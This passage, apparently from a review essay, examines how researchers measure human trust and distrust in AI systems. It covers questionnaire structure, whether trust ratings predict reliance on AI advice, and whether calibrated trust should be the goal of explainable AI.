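But people who tend to choose high numbers would produce a similar pattern, because their habit adds something positive to every correlation. Suppose the underlying correlations with positive emotions are 0.29 for trust and −0.29 for distrust. Adding 0.12 to both gives the observed 0.41 and −0.17. For negative emotions, adding 0.07 to −0.39 and 0.39 gives −0.32 and 0.46. The differences are therefore at most weak evidence against a single attitude, although this doesn't prove that a response habit caused them.

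The two groups of statements also differ in subject. Several of the unfavourable ones suggest bad motives, while the favourable ones are mostly about reliability or confidence. A chatbot that swaps 50 and 5,000 is unreliable, but many people would not call it underhanded. The second factor might therefore partly separate suspicion about motives from doubts about competence. The favourable statement about integrity doesn't fit this explanation neatly, since it loaded at 0.75 on the trust factor.

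Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the wording could explain their result, but they argue that a psychological construct should rest on theory rather than on statistics alone. Favourable and unfavourable items also form separate factors in the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire about how easy a product is to use. James Lewis and Jeff Sauro still recommended a single usability score, because no theory treats the two kinds of item as different constructs. Trust and distrust differ from this case because there is a theory that treats them as separate constructs.

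This reply makes it more plausible that trust and distrust are two constructs, but it can't show that these five items measure distrust. The factor analysis would look much the same whether the theory were true or the items differed only in wording. In a preprint of *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and colleagues say their study should not be taken as "the final verdict" on the question.

Newer questionnaires are designed to measure distrust as well as trust, but the way people answer can still make the results misleading. Kopka and colleagues' TAIGHA scale for AI health advice measures trust and distrust separately, each with a part about thoughts and a part about feelings. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) introduces another scale and uses latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. The groups differed in how they combined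 trust and distrust, but people who agree with every statement would also form a group that appears high in both.

### Why a high alpha does not settle the question

A high alpha for all 12 items doesn't show that they measure one thing, so it isn't enough to justify a total score. Suppose that, after the distrust items are reverse-scored, the seven trust items correlate at 0.7 with each other, as do the five distrust items, but the correlation between any trust item and any distrust item is only 0.2. Alpha for all 12 items would still be about 0.9.

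Of the 66 pairs of items, 31 combine two trust items or two distrust items, and 35 combine a trust item with a distrust item. The mean correlation is therefore (31 × 0.7 + 35 × 0.2) / 66 = 0.435, which gives an alpha of 0.90.

Most researchers would call that excellent. To find the correlation between the two group scores, divide their covariance by the product of their standard deviations. With standardised items, the covariance is 35 × 0.2 = 7. The variance of the trust total is 7 + 42 × 0.7 = 36.4, and that of the distrust total is 5 + 20 × 0.7 = 19. The correlation is therefore

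7 / √(36.4 × 19) = 0.27

so one score accounts for only about 7% of the variance in the other. A doctor's trust score would be a poor guide to her distrust score, and alpha would give no warning.

Scharowski and colleagues' figures imply that alpha for all 12 items in their study would be about 0.94, as high as for the trust items alone. A researcher who looked only at alpha would have no reason to suspect the poor fit that led Scharowski and colleagues to reject the one-factor model.

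### One score or two

In May 2025, McGrath and colleagues published a validation of the Jian scale as a measure of trust in AI, using the total score. In June, Scharowski and colleagues advised researchers never to combine the items into a total. They recommended averaging items 1 to 5 for distrust, without reversing them, and items 6 to 12 for trust.

Both teams have supporting evidence because a total score can work for one purpose and fail for another. McGrath and colleagues compared people who had read about good and bad systems. In Scharowski and colleagues' videos, the difference between good and bad systems changed trust and distrust by almost equal amounts in opposite directions, so a total would have detected it. An experimenter who wants to know whether a more accurate system earns more trust will probably reach the same conclusion with either method. But someone interpreting one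 doctor's score of 4 needs to know whether she has mixed feelings, moderate trust or no opinion, and a total doesn't distinguish between these.

A total score may also be meaningful even if trust and distrust are partly separate. *A Bifactor Model of Trait Trust, Distrust, and Suspicion* (Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues, 2022) compared models of people's general tendencies to trust, distrust and be suspicious. The best-fitting model had one general factor that affected answers to all three scales. The study measured lasting traits rather than attitudes to a particular system, so the result may not apply to the Jian scale. But it does show that researchers need not choose between treating trust and distrust as a single dimension and treating them as unrelated.

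The safest course is to report both the trust and distrust scores. Readers can calculate the total from them as (7T + 5(8 − D)) / 12, where T is the average trust score and D the average distrust score before reversing, but they can't recover the two scores from the total. Researchers can report both without claiming that distrust is a separate construct, since the scores are useful for checking whether the two kinds of item behave differently.

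### Experiments that could decide it

Another factor analysis of the same 12 items will not separate distrust from unfavourable wording, because every distrust item is worded unfavourably. Researchers could instead write four kinds of statement, such as "I trust the system", "I do not trust the system", "I distrust the system" and "I do not distrust the system". If distrust is more than low trust, the two statements about trust should load on one factor and the two about distrust on another. If people are reacting to favourable and unfavourable wording, "I trust" should load with "I do not distrust", and "I do not trust" with "I distrust". Some people would find the double negative confusing, so the study would need several versions of each statement and good attention checks.

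A stronger test would try to produce the four kinds of user in Lewicki's framework. An experimenter could randomly assign doctors to read favorable reports about how an AI system diagnoses blood clots, unfavorable reports, both, or neither. All the reports should concern the same task, so that nobody can trust the system for one job and distrust it for another. If trust and distrust are one scale, doctors who read both kinds of report and doctors who read neither should give similar, middling answers. If they are two scales, doctors who read both kinds should score higher on trust and on distrust than doctors who read neither.

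Random assignment would spread people who agree with everything evenly across the groups, so their habit could not explain a difference between the groups. The questionnaire should include a "don't know" option, because a doctor with no information might otherwise circle 1 throughout to show that she has no opinion.

The experimenter could also record what the doctors do. Scharowski and colleagues suggest testing whether high distrust predicts reliance better than low trust does. If Luhmann was right that distrust makes people protect themselves, distrust scores should also predict how often doctors double-check the system, even among doctors with the same trust score.

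## Whether trust ratings predict what people do

Designers measure trust mainly because they expect it to affect behaviour. A hospital might ask its doctors how much they trust an AI system to learn which of them will follow its wrong diagnoses or ignore its right ones. Critics say that a trust score that doesn't track reliance can't be used to predict this, and so is useless for design. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave an early warning in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and argued that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

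Defenders of questionnaires reply that trust ratings should predict reliance only weakly, because reliance also depends on workload, risk, self-confidence and instructions. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) found that people managing a simulated warehouse used automation more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in themselves. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) add time pressure and the consequences of the decision as factors, and point out that many programmers use AI assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who relied heavily on AI even though they complained of its invented facts and weak mathematics.

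If trust is only one of several causes of reliance, the correlation between the two can be well below 1 even when researchers measure both perfectly. Suppose that a doctor's reliance on an AI has only four causes: trust, self-confidence, workload and risk. If these are independent of each other and affect reliance equally, each accounts for a quarter of its variance, so trust correlates with reliance at √0.25 = 0.50.

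This defence could protect any questionnaire, even one unrelated to trust. Researchers count it in the scale's favour when ratings predict behaviour, or even intentions, but can blame workload when they don't.

Defenders of trust scales can avoid this problem by saying in advance when trust ratings should strongly predict reliance. Patton cites a theory by Hoff and Bashir that trust and reliance are less closely related when people can't judge how much the automation is helping them, and when they have less freedom to decide. A trust scale should therefore predict reliance best among people who have seen how well the system works and can choose freely whether to use it. If a scale failed to predict reliance even among these people, after accounting for workload and self-confidence, it would be hard to defend.

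### What the behavioural measures count

The critics' argument also depends on whether researchers can measure reliance well. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the system's. Suppose a doctor gets 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses right by herself, the system gets 90% right, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases even if she never looks at the system's advice.

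Researchers can exclude such coincidences by asking for an answer before showing the advice, then counting how often people switch. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this procedure. But switching also depends on how sure people are of their first answer, so a doctor who was guessing may switch even if she barely trusts the system.

Other measures depend on whether the advice was right. The table lists the common ones and, for each, something other than trust that could produce a high score.

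| Measure | What researchers count | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the advice | Reaching the same answer independently |
| Switching | Changes to the system's answer | Doubt about one's own answer |
| Overreliance | Final answers that match wrong advice | Making the same mistake independently |
| Underreliance | Final answers that reject right advice | Confidence in one's own wrong answer |
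| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice after a wrong first answer | Skill at recognising good advice |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept despite wrong advice | Knowledge of the subject, or stubbornness |

Suppose a doctor and the system disagree about 20 yes-or-no diagnoses, and the system is right in 12 of them. If she switches to the system's answer in 9 of those 12 cases, her relative AI reliance is 9/12 = 75%. If she also switches in 2 of the 8 cases where she was right, she keeps her correct answer in the other 6, so her relative self-reliance is 6/8 = 75%. A colleague who always switches scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who never switches scores the reverse.

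The colleague who always switches may trust the system most, but the first doctor uses it best. A trust score should therefore predict how often people follow advice, right or wrong, but it can't show whether they are good at telling the two apart. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about using generative AI, similarly concludes that a high or low trust score cannot establish good judgement. This is a good reason not to use trust ratings to measure appropriate reliance, but they may still measure trust.

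### Comparing one person with another

Patton collected 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they used automation or followed its advice. The correlations averaged 0.15, so the ratings accounted for about 2% of the differences in behaviour. The highest, 0.71, came from six people in one of Muir and Moray's pasteurisation experiments. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to nearly 1. The two largest samples, of 360 people each, gave 0.30 and 0.09.

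Ratings seemed to predict eye movements somewhat better. People who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. But that figure comes from only two studies, one with 35 people and the other with six, and leaves out a third study in which people had to click to see more information.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also found a low average correlation. They separately reviewed experiments that varied the automation's reliability, and found that better automation raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. So ratings and use can both rise when a system improves, even though the people who trust it most don't necessarily use it most.

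Studies of particular systems have had mixed results. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked people to judge factual claims with the help of an AI system. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) studied US Army aviators, and *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) studied lay people and doctors. The table compares their results with Porter and Fealing's test of the TOAST questionnaire.

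| Study | People and task | Stakes | When people rated trust | Link with behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | 208 online workers, 8 claims each | Flat payment | Once, at the end | 0.43 with using the AI's prediction |
| Ranes and colleagues | 17 aviators, 4 simulator trials each | None described | After each trial | No significant link with use |
| Porter and Fealing | 294 online workers sorting pictures | Bonuses of up to $1 | Three times | −0.03 between final ratings and response to rising penalties |
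| Srinivasan and Thomason | 60 lay people and 20 doctors, 30 questions each | $0.10 per right answer | After each question | 0.80 to 0.95 with switching, across levels of trust |

The aviators had to do four jobs at once and could hand any of them to the automation. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their scores on the Jian scale predicted how long they used it. Their use depended much more on the job. They turned the automation on without being prompted in 59 of 68 opportunities when managing resources and in 51 of 68 when tracking a target, but in only 25 of 68 for communications and 24 of 68 for monitoring the system. When the automation prompted them to use it, they were more likely to accept if their workload was high.

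Ranes and colleagues conclude that trust questionnaires alone are not enough to predict what aviators will do. Defenders of the questionnaires would also expect the effects of workload and task. However, with 17 people, a correlation between average trust and average use would have to exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The aviators also used automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. If they considered both good enough, differences in trust would have had little effect on their behaviour.

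The positive result from Warren and colleagues also has weaknesses. For each claim, people could either use the AI's prediction or choose to do more research. They used 73% of the right predictions and 36% of the wrong ones, but faced no penalty for a wrong choice. People rated their trust only after making their choices, and the questionnaire covered their intentions as well as their beliefs. Both of these weaknesses may inflate the correlation, and Kopka and colleagues' test of the TAIGHA scale shares them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats the figures from Warren and colleagues' experiment but calls the same ratings "subjective reliance". If that name is right, we can learn little about trust from the correlation.

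Warren and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.43 between trust and use of the predictions across the whole sample, but negative correlations in all three of the groups that make it up (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups had similar levels of trust and used the predictions about equally often, so differences between them don't seem to explain the discrepancy. The three negative figures average −0.29, which is exactly the correlation the paper gives between trust and use of the evidence behind the predictions, so they may belong to that result. The overall figure agrees with the paper's regression.

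Whether ratings predict behaviour may also depend on which dimension of trust they measure. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people discussed a decision with a conversational AI, and between 38% and 44% of them changed from approval to rejection. Trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance on it (standardised weight 0.21, p = 0.04), but the other dimensions of trust did not. The result needs repeating because only one of several dimensions was significant, and only just. It does fit Muir and Moray's finding that competence was the main basis of their operators' trust.

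### How measurement error weakens the link

Random error in the ratings and in the measure of behaviour also makes the correlation look smaller than it is. If the errors are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of behaviour)

Suppose the true correlation between doctors' trust and reliance is 0.50, as in the example with four equal causes. If a single trust question has a reliability of 0.50, and a count of how often each doctor followed the system has a reliability of 0.60, a researcher would observe a correlation of about 0.50 × √(0.50 × 0.60) = 0.27.

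A count of behaviour can be unreliable even though researchers can see exactly what people did. Eight decisions are a small sample of how a doctor usually behaves, and a few unusual cases could change her total. The formula for alpha applies to decisions as well as to questionnaire items. If each pair of decisions correlates at 0.16 across doctors, eight of them have a reliability of (8 × 0.16) / (1 + 7 × 0.16) = 0.60.

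Measurement error can explain part of some weak correlations, but not all of the weakness. If the same reliabilities applied to the studies that Patton collected, the average correlation of 0.15 would imply a true correlation of 0.15 / 0.55 = 0.27, and trust would account for only 7% of the variance in reliance. Many trust questionnaires are also more reliable than a single question, so error would weaken their correlations less. Researchers who use this argument to defend trust ratings should report the reliability of both measures.

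### Following the same people over time

Comparing people with each other may be the wrong way to test whether trust predicts behavior, because trust changes with experience. A doctor who generally follows a system's advice may follow it less after the system has misled her. Srinivasan and Thomason come closest to measuring this. Their participants answered a question by themselves, saw a simulated AI's advice and stated confidence, and gave a final answer. After learning the right answer, they rated how much they trusted the AI to help them, from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with what the person did on the next question.

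The experiment used school science questions and, for the doctors, made-up patients to diagnose. The AI was right 71% of the time in two versions and 64% in the third, where it was also overconfident. The researchers left out cases where people already agreed with the AI, grouped the rest by level of trust, and calculated how often people switched at each level. The correlations between trust and switching ranged from 0.80 to 0.95.

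People followed both correct and incorrect advice more often when their trust was higher, as they should if the ratings measure trust. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's incorrect diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. People gave each rating before the choice it was meant to predict, so they could not have picked the rating to justify that choice.

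However, a correlation between group averages can be much higher than one across individual decisions. Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 20% at a trust rating of 0 to 70% at a rating of 10, or 5 percentage points per point of trust. If researchers average enough decisions at each rating, the correlation between trust and the switching rate will be close to 1. But each decision is either a switch (1) or not (0), with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the correlation across individual decisions is only 0.05 × 2.5 / 0.5 = 0.25.

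So the figures of 0.80 to 0.95 don't contradict the weak correlations from other studies, and they don't mean that a doctor's next decision can be confidently predicted from a rating. The analysis also combined decisions from different people, so some of the pattern may come from people who trusted the AI and switched to its answers throughout, rather than from changes in anyone's trust. Separating these explanations would require comparing each person's high-trust and low-trust decisions.

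### What a trust score tells a designer

Even if trust scores predicted behaviour, designers might not learn from them what to change. Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, ask what a 5 on a seven-point scale means and how it differs from a 6. Nobody has a tested model that connects these numbers to risk and the system's real quality. A self-driving car could receive the same score whether its mistake causes a delay or kills a passenger.

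Suppose an experiment finds that one method of explanation gets an average trust rating of 5 and another gets 6. A designer could choose the second, but the ratings don't show whether 6 is too high, or what to do if it is. Benk and colleagues also point out that most experiments last a single session and give each person a fixed role, usually supervising the AI.

Benk and colleagues give the example of an AI in use at an orthopaedic clinic, where it looks for small fractures in X-rays. Surgeons, trainees, patients and data engineers interact with it differently, and the clinic may later change what it uses the AI for. A surgeon may rely on it for a second opinion while an engineer tests it for faults. Averaging their trust scores would hide these differences. Benk and colleagues suggest either measuring trust separately in each of these interactions or studying more specific things, such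 as whether an explanation is useful.

They argue convincingly against a single average, but they seem to go too far in doubting that researchers can compare two designs without understanding what the values mean. A difference between randomly assigned groups can be informative even if nobody knows what a rating of 5 means.

Designers can also use trust ratings without a complete theory of what they measure. In another experiment with science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason made people wait ten seconds before giving a final answer whenever their trust rating was above 8. The delay reduced overreliance and improved accuracy when trust was high. They had chosen the threshold by looking at how people with different ratings behaved. It worked for one task and one question about trust, so another setting, such as a hospital, would have to find its own.

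### A test that would settle the matter

A decisive study would give people something to lose, ask them to make many decisions with a system whose errors the researchers know, and record their trust before each decision. Planting errors in the diagnosis of real patients would be unethical, so researchers could use old cases with known outcomes and let doctors gain or lose a meaningful part of a day's pay depending on their accuracy.

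Each doctor might diagnose 100 cases. Before seeing the system's advice on a case, she would give her own diagnosis and rate her confidence in it, her workload and her trust in the system. She would then see the advice and decide whether to follow it. The researchers would spread the system's errors randomly across easy and hard cases. They would not ask some of the doctors for ratings, in case answering questions about trust changes how people behave.

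With this many decisions, the researchers could estimate the reliability of both the ratings and the behaviour. They could also check whether more trusting doctors switch more often, and whether the same doctor switches more often when her trust is higher. A valid trust scale should predict switching to both right and wrong advice when workload and self-confidence are similar. If a reliable scale didn't predict switching this way, its defenders could no longer blame instructions, low stakes or measurement error. They could still say that the scale measures an attitude, but they would have to give up Lee and See's view that this attitude guides reliance.

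Before each case, the doctors should also say how many of the next ten diagnoses they expect the system to get right. If their answers predict switching as well as the trust scale does, the scale may be measuring only perceived trustworthiness, and a designer could ask this one question instead.

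## The case for making trust the goal of explainable AI

Researchers who want explanations to affect trust disagree about what the effect should be. Some want explanations to raise trust, so that people accept useful systems. Others want people to trust a system only as much as it deserves, so a good explanation should sometimes lower trust. Papers often state the two goals in nearly the same words, but an explanation can raise trust while making people worse at telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

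### Trust as a route to acceptance

People hoped that explanations would win users over long before modern AI. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that reasons with rules taken from specialists) that advised physicians on treating infections. Its developers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that its explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command to display the rule the program was using, and the team realised that an English translation would help justify the program's questions to a physician. Later versions let the user type "WHY" repeatedly to follow the reasoning up to its main goal.

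The developers eventually gave five reasons for explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. On acceptance, they argued that people who find a system's reasoning sensible on a few test cases will be more likely to trust it on new ones. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on the system's advice, so they have to understand it and may sometimes need persuading. In the team's survey of 200 physicians, good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable system. The survey did not test whether explanations would improve physicians' decisions.

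Later researchers tested whether explanations increase acceptance. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, asked 20 auditors to evaluate an expert system's output and found that explanations could make its advice more acceptable. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) found the same for recommender systems, which suggest products or films. By 2007 the aim had become trust itself. Wang and Benbasat (2007), in *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, proposed explanations as a way to strengthen shoppers' trust in online advice.

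Davis, Glenski and colleagues, who criticize this goal, trace its history in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*. They quote a 2005 paper in which Bilgic and Mooney argued that users benefit from a system's recommendations only if they trust and accept them. They also describe a more recent project that aimed to make people trust a home heating system enough to stop interfering with it.

The heating example suits the argument well because the system may do better than its users and a mistake probably does them little harm. The argument can also hold when more is at stake. If a doctor diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly and an AI system diagnoses 90 correctly, she helps fewer patients by ignoring it. But someone has to establish first that the system is that good, and an explanation that makes people accept a good system might also make them accept a bad one.

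Much of this work assumes that explainability is a suitable means of facilitating trust, which Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) call the explainability-trust hypothesis in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*. They doubt the hypothesis, but they quote 12 statements from other papers to show how widespread it is, including the claim that "explainability will also enhance trust at the user side". They quote another five that are more cautious, mostly because these statements refer to "appropriate" trust.

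Some of the 12 statements are claims that explanations raise trust, and others are claims that people won't trust a system without explanations. These claims are different, because a doctor might refuse to trust any system that never explains itself, yet trust a particular system no more after reading a poor explanation from it.

Kästner and colleagues also distinguish two motives for wanting people to trust a system. A developer may want more people to use a product, whether or not it deserves their trust. Society may want people to trust technology that is reliable. The acceptance argument applies to the developer's motive whether or not the system is reliable, but to society's only if it is.

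Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that opacity undermines trust and holds back adoption, especially where the stakes are high. They want explanations to cover the data and the quality of the model as well as its outputs, which could help users notice faults. However, they define trustworthiness as the system's ability "to be trusted by the user". By that definition, an inaccurate but persuasive system is trustworthy, and it is hard to say that anyone trusts a system too much.

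### Trust that fits the system

DARPA's explainable AI programme made the more demanding goal popular. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the agency wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. One intended user was an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm and has to decide which to pursue. Such algorithms often produce false alarms, so explanations should help her discard some recommendations as well as follow others.

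The programme began in 2017 and funded 11 teams to build explainable systems, plus one to study the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the teams would test their systems by having people do a task with full, partial or no explanations, or with a conventional system that could not explain itself. The planned measures were users' satisfaction, understanding of the system, performance, ability to correct its errors, and "appropriate future use and trust".

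Trust was one of several aims in the 2016 call, but *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes calibrating users' trust as the primary goal in DARPA's framework.

Other researchers had the same idea at about the same time. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* cites the 2016 paper in which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, one of the first popular methods for explaining the predictions of complex models. They thought explanations would help people decide when to trust a prediction and when not to.

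Hoffman and colleagues added that people always have a mix of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust. If an image classifier makes a mistake no human would make, a user might stop believing any of its answers, including the many that are right. Further explanations could help her work out which kinds of image it handles badly.

### How Jacovi and colleagues define warranted trust

DARPA's call did not define the vague word "appropriate". *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) builds a definition in three steps.

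Jacovi and colleagues start with vulnerability, which Lee and See's definition of trust also requires. A loan officer can trust an AI system's credit score only if she believes that the score could be wrong and that a wrong score would be bad for her. Many experiments don't meet this condition. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven datasets that researchers use to study explanations of language-processing models, and judged that only two or three involved tasks that take a person considerable effort and where a mistake would cause some harm. In their view, asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

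The next step is to state the contract, meaning what the user trusts the system to do. A contract might be to give accurate answers, protect privacy or avoid racial discrimination. A doctor can trust a system to keep one contract and distrust it on another, and an explanation that helps the doctor judge accuracy may be no help in judging privacy.

Even a contract about accuracy needs to be specific. Their example is a yes-or-no system that is no more accurate than a coin toss. Suppose it is right for 40 of 50 older patients but only 10 of 50 younger ones. If an explanation reveals this pattern, a doctor can follow the system's answers for older patients and reverse them for younger ones, and she will be right in 80 of 100 cases. The system's accuracy hasn't changed, but she can now anticipate when it is likely to be right.

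Finally, a user's trust is warranted if it comes from the system's trustworthiness, meaning its ability to keep the contract. One test is whether the doctor's trust would fall if someone secretly made the system worse. If she trusts the system because its screen looks professional, her trust would stay the same, so it is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which an interface could make doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate.

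Jacovi and colleagues treat warranted trust as another name for calibrated trust, but their definition allows trust to be one without the other, so a designer needs trust to have both the right cause and the right level. A doctor might trust an excellent system the right amount, but only because its screen impressed her. They accept that such trust is unwarranted, even though the system will perform as well as she expects. Conversely, a doctor's trust might rise and fall with the system's accuracy but always be too high, which would make it warranted but badly calibrated.

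Trustworthiness can cause trust in two ways. People may trust a doctor because she cites respectable studies, or because she has a long record of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on a system's reasoning intrinsic, and trust based on its record or test results extrinsic. They think explanations are uniquely suited to giving ordinary users intrinsic trust. For an explanation to do this, the user has to understand the system's real reasoning, and that reasoning has to match her idea of how someone should make such a decision. A patient who doesn't know how doctors diagnose blood clots could follow every branch of a simple decision tree and still have no grounds for trusting it.

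On this account, an explanation can succeed by making the system more trustworthy, by increasing trust in a trustworthy system, or by increasing distrust in an untrustworthy one. Jacovi and colleagues count warranted distrust as a success because a system that meets every contract may be too hard to build. For example, a doctor who knows that a system fails on rare skin diseases can still use it for lung scans.

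### Where the two goals conflict

Explanations can increase acceptance without improving decisions. In a hypothetical example, an AI system gives yes-or-no diagnoses for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A decision is appropriate if the doctor follows a right diagnosis or rejects a wrong one.

| Hypothetical results for 100 patients | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
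| Right answers she follows (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong answers she follows (of 20) | 10 | 17 |
| All answers she follows | 80 | 93 |
| Wrong answers she rejects (of 20) | 10 | 3 |
| Appropriate decisions | 70 + 10 = 80 | 76 + 3 = 79 |

The explanations succeed if the goal is acceptance, because reliance rises from 80 to 93, but they fail if the goal is appropriate trust. The doctor used to reject half of the system's wrong answers and now rejects only 15% of them. With explanations, she makes slightly fewer appropriate decisions than the 80 she would have made by following the system every time.

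A different explanation might lead her to follow 72 right answers and only 4 wrong ones, rejecting the other 16 wrong answers. Her reliance would fall to 76, but she would make 72 + 16 = 88 appropriate decisions. A designer who judged explanations by how often users accept the AI's answers would reject this one.

Counting appropriate decisions treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they may not be. In the table, explanations lead people to follow wrong advice seven more times and to reject right advice six fewer times. The explanations would be worth having if rejecting right advice did more than 7/6 as much harm as following wrong advice. That could be so if the system is mostly right when it warns of a clot and doctors tend to dismiss its warnings. Supporters of appropriate trust therefore need to know how much harm each kind of mistake does as well as how often people make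 it.

### Reasons to keep trust central

The example includes only counts of decisions, so a critic might ask why trust should be the goal at all. One answer is that people will trust or distrust a system whatever its designers do. Hoffman and colleagues note that some users believe a computer's output simply because it comes from a computer, while others want reasons. According to Kästner and colleagues, trust also depends on marketing, experience with similar systems and the attitudes of the people around the user. If a hospital ignores its doctors' trust, these influences will still shape it, and many have little to do with how well the system diagnoses clots. Doctors can at least learn something about the system itself from explanations, although they might learn it more easily from a published error rate.

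Users can also rarely check every output. A doctor with time to verify each diagnosis independently would hardly need the system. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply to fields that resemble auditing, where decisions are very important and hard to verify. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* describes a physician who accepts an AI system's predictions because she has delegated the task of making them. Someone who delegates a task must decide how much to rely on the result before knowing whether it is right.

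Explanations help with this only when they are easier to check than the answer. A doctor may see within seconds that a system based its diagnosis on a pacemaker wire instead of an artery. But checking a list of 200 numerical weights could take her longer than reading the scan herself.

Finally, both too much trust and too little cause harm. Kästner and colleagues describe a judge who trusts a racist system for assessing defendants, and an elderly driver who distrusts a navigation system that would get them home safely. Davis and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants trusted a system too much, predicting that it would be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in only 42.9%.

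Counting bad decisions would reveal this harm without measuring trust, as the critic can point out, but it wouldn't show why doctors made them. A doctor might follow wrong advice because she overestimates the system, in which case she needs better information about it, or because she has no time to think, in which case she needs fewer patients. Measuring trust could help a hospital tell these cases apart, if the measure works.

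Recent papers still support the goal, though sometimes with reservations. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), which pools the results of earlier studies, discusses explanatory cues as a way to increase trust but also raises the ethical problem of explanations that support false claims. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* judges the field by whether it calibrates the trust of users, regulators and especially non-experts, but recommends verification and certification by experts as a more reliable route to trustworthy AI.

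### What a questionnaire would have to measure

A researcher who wants to show that explanations improve calibration can't just report that average trust went up. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring trust, changing the system's trustworthiness, for instance by handicapping it, then measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust is warranted. To test explanations this way, an experimenter could give them to only some of the participants. Suppose the average ratings on a seven-point scale were as follows.

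| Hypothetical trust ratings | Good system | Handicapped system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| With explanations | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

Explanations lower the average rating across both systems from 4.75 to 4.5, which would disappoint someone who wanted acceptance. But they also make trust depend much more on how good the system is, which is what Jacovi and colleagues want. This test requires a questionnaire that detects distrust as well as trust, and participants who have something to lose.

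The statements should also be about a particular task. Suppose a system is right about 95% of clots and 60% of rare skin diseases. One doctor expects it to be right 80% of the time on both, and another expects 90% and 60%. Their average expectations are close, at 80% and 75%, so they might answer a general question about "the system" the same way, even though the first doctor's expectations are off by an average of 17.5 percentage points per task and the second's by only 2.5.

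Users can't simply report whether their own trust is appropriate. In developing their scale of satisfaction with explanations, Hoffman and colleagues included the statement that the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool. A doctor misled by a convincing explanation could sincerely agree with this statement.

Even a questionnaire that met all these requirements wouldn't establish the right level of trust. A difference of 2.0 points between systems doesn't show whether 5.5 is too high for the good one. Researchers could directly compare the percentage accuracy people expect with the system's actual accuracy, but people's expectations measure only perceived trustworthiness. The right level of trust for a given accuracy also depends on how much a mistake would harm the patient.

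## The case for giving explainable AI a different goal

If researchers can't say how much trust is right for a given system, they may do better to give explainable AI a different goal. Critics reject trust as a goal for different reasons. Some doubt that trust can show whether an explanation is useful. Others would rather improve the system than its users' attitude toward it. Others think that explanations encourage the checking that trust is supposed to make unnecessary, and some philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine.

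### Measuring usefulness instead

The early developers who used explanations to win acceptance understood their own programs. When neural networks took over in the 2010s, developers needed explanations themselves, to find out how their systems worked and how to improve them. Davis and colleagues argue that researchers kept linking explanations to trust anyway, more from habit than for any good reason.

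Their argument starts from the idea that an explanation, like a chart, is valuable only for what it helps people do. There is usually no correct explanation to compare it with. They also believe that trust grows naturally as people use a system that is reliable and benefits them. A designer who aims at trust directly may hide the system's real limits and raise trust above the level that experience would support. They compare this to "metric hacking", improving a score without improving the thing it stands for.

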